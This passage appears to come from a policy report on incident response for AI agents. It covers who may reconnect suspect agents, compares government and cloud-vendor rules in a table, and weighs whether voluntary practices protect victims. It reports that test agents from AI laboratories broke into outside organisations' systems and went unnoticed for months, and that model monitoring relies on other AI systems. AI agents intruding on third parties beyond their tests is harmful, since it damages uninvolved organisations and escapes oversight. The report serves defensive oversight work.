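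DTCC's clearing agencies require a second approver for reconnection, who helps most if they have separate information. If two executives read the same summary, and it leaves out the message board, both are likely to approve. One of them should hear directly from the investigators or an outside auditor. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that some critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know more about intrusions but may know less about why a model misbehaves, so clearing an agent could require both kinds of organisation.

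Authority is harder to assign when one company makes the model and another runs the agent. The provider can stop serving a suspect model, which would stop all six of the hypothetical company's agents. The company can also disconnect its agents even if the provider considers the model sound. Either can isolate the agents alone, but both must agree to reconnect them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists as future work clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. It also lists updating SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response. The update would carry out a federal plan, quoted by Raunak and Cihon, to build AI into existing incident procedures instead of creating separate ones.

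### The rules compared

The table sets out the main rules. A dash means that no rule is confirmed, which does not establish that there is none.

| Guidance | Trigger | Who decides | What is cut off | Evidence for return | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October practices (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Control incident or near-miss, by the operator's own criteria | A written policy with automatic enforcement; executives for pauses and restarts | Undesired agent activity | Verified and strengthened containment | General monitoring, with checks on the monitors |
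| May guidance (six agencies) | — | — | Broad access, from the start | — | Continuous monitoring and regular assessments |
| November alert (CISA) | Signs of an automated intrusion | People authorised in advance | Whatever the approved action covers | None | General network monitoring |
| AISI's own restart | Agents' actions against real people | AISI | Highest-risk cyber evaluations | Three changes named in advance | Real-time monitoring of evaluations |
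| AWS | Departure from the agent's baseline | Software, with a manual override | Credentials and calls | — | — |
| Google Cloud | Suspected compromise of an identity | The customer | The running instance, service account and keys | — | — |
| Copilot Studio | An administrator's judgement | An administrator | Use of the agent | — | — |

AISI's three changes come closest to a release criterion that an outsider could check, but the outsider could confirm only whether AISI made the changes, not how well they worked. As worded, practice 7 includes a step but no standard for completing it. None of the confirmed rules sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum failure rate or a minimum testing period. DTCC's 72 hours of normal operation is measurable, but it would be a poor test for agents because an instruction can lie dormant for longer than that.

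Monitoring can also fail after a restart. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The October practices caution against relying on AI systems alone. Practice 4, validating and securing the monitors, is particularly important after a restart. If a monitor missed the first incident, the operator should find out why before relying on it to detect another.

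### Whether the practices neglect victims

In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells threat detection and incident response for cloud systems and stands to gain business when potential victims prepare for attacks. The objection still deserves an answer, because the organisations that agents broke into in 2026 had no part in the tests.

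The practices include coordinating with affected parties (practice 8), notifying the government (practice 9) and sharing information publicly (practice 10). NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents and send information. A company that found an agent in its systems could use such a channel to alert the laboratory responsible, which might then stop the agent sooner.

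These measures work only if somebody knows whose agent it is. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure to discover that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about three months. A duty to coordinate with victims would not have helped them during those months, because Anthropic did not know there were any victims. A victim could contact every major laboratory, but each would have to search its records before answering.

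Reporting to the government could help with this if both victims and laboratories do it. An agency that received a victim's list of stolen credentials and a laboratory's list of suspicious connections could match them without either company knowing about the other. But the laboratory would have to report suspicious activity before it knew whether anyone had been harmed. The practices are also voluntary, so a laboratory that fears lawsuits may disclose little.

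Victims also need guidance, because the October practices mainly address the organisations running the agents. SANS, a security training organisation, offers a self-check that companies can use to see whether their incident plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test. The plan should state whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. The self-check also covers whether the company could continue its investigation if its AI provider refused to process the evidence. A provider's safeguards may block analysis of attack code even when a victim requests it.

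A victim needs evidence held by the operator to decide when its own systems are safe to reconnect. With logs of what the agents did, it could identify which machines to rebuild and which credentials to replace. SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their software and data, or could only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. A victim with complete logs from the operator might be able to prove that some of its systems had not been tampered with. Without those logs, it would have to rebuild everything the agents could have reached.

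The objection is therefore strongest on timing and enforcement. Practices 5 and 8 could give victims what they need if an operator preserves its records and hands them over quickly, but the operator must first notice the incident and then choose to follow voluntary advice.
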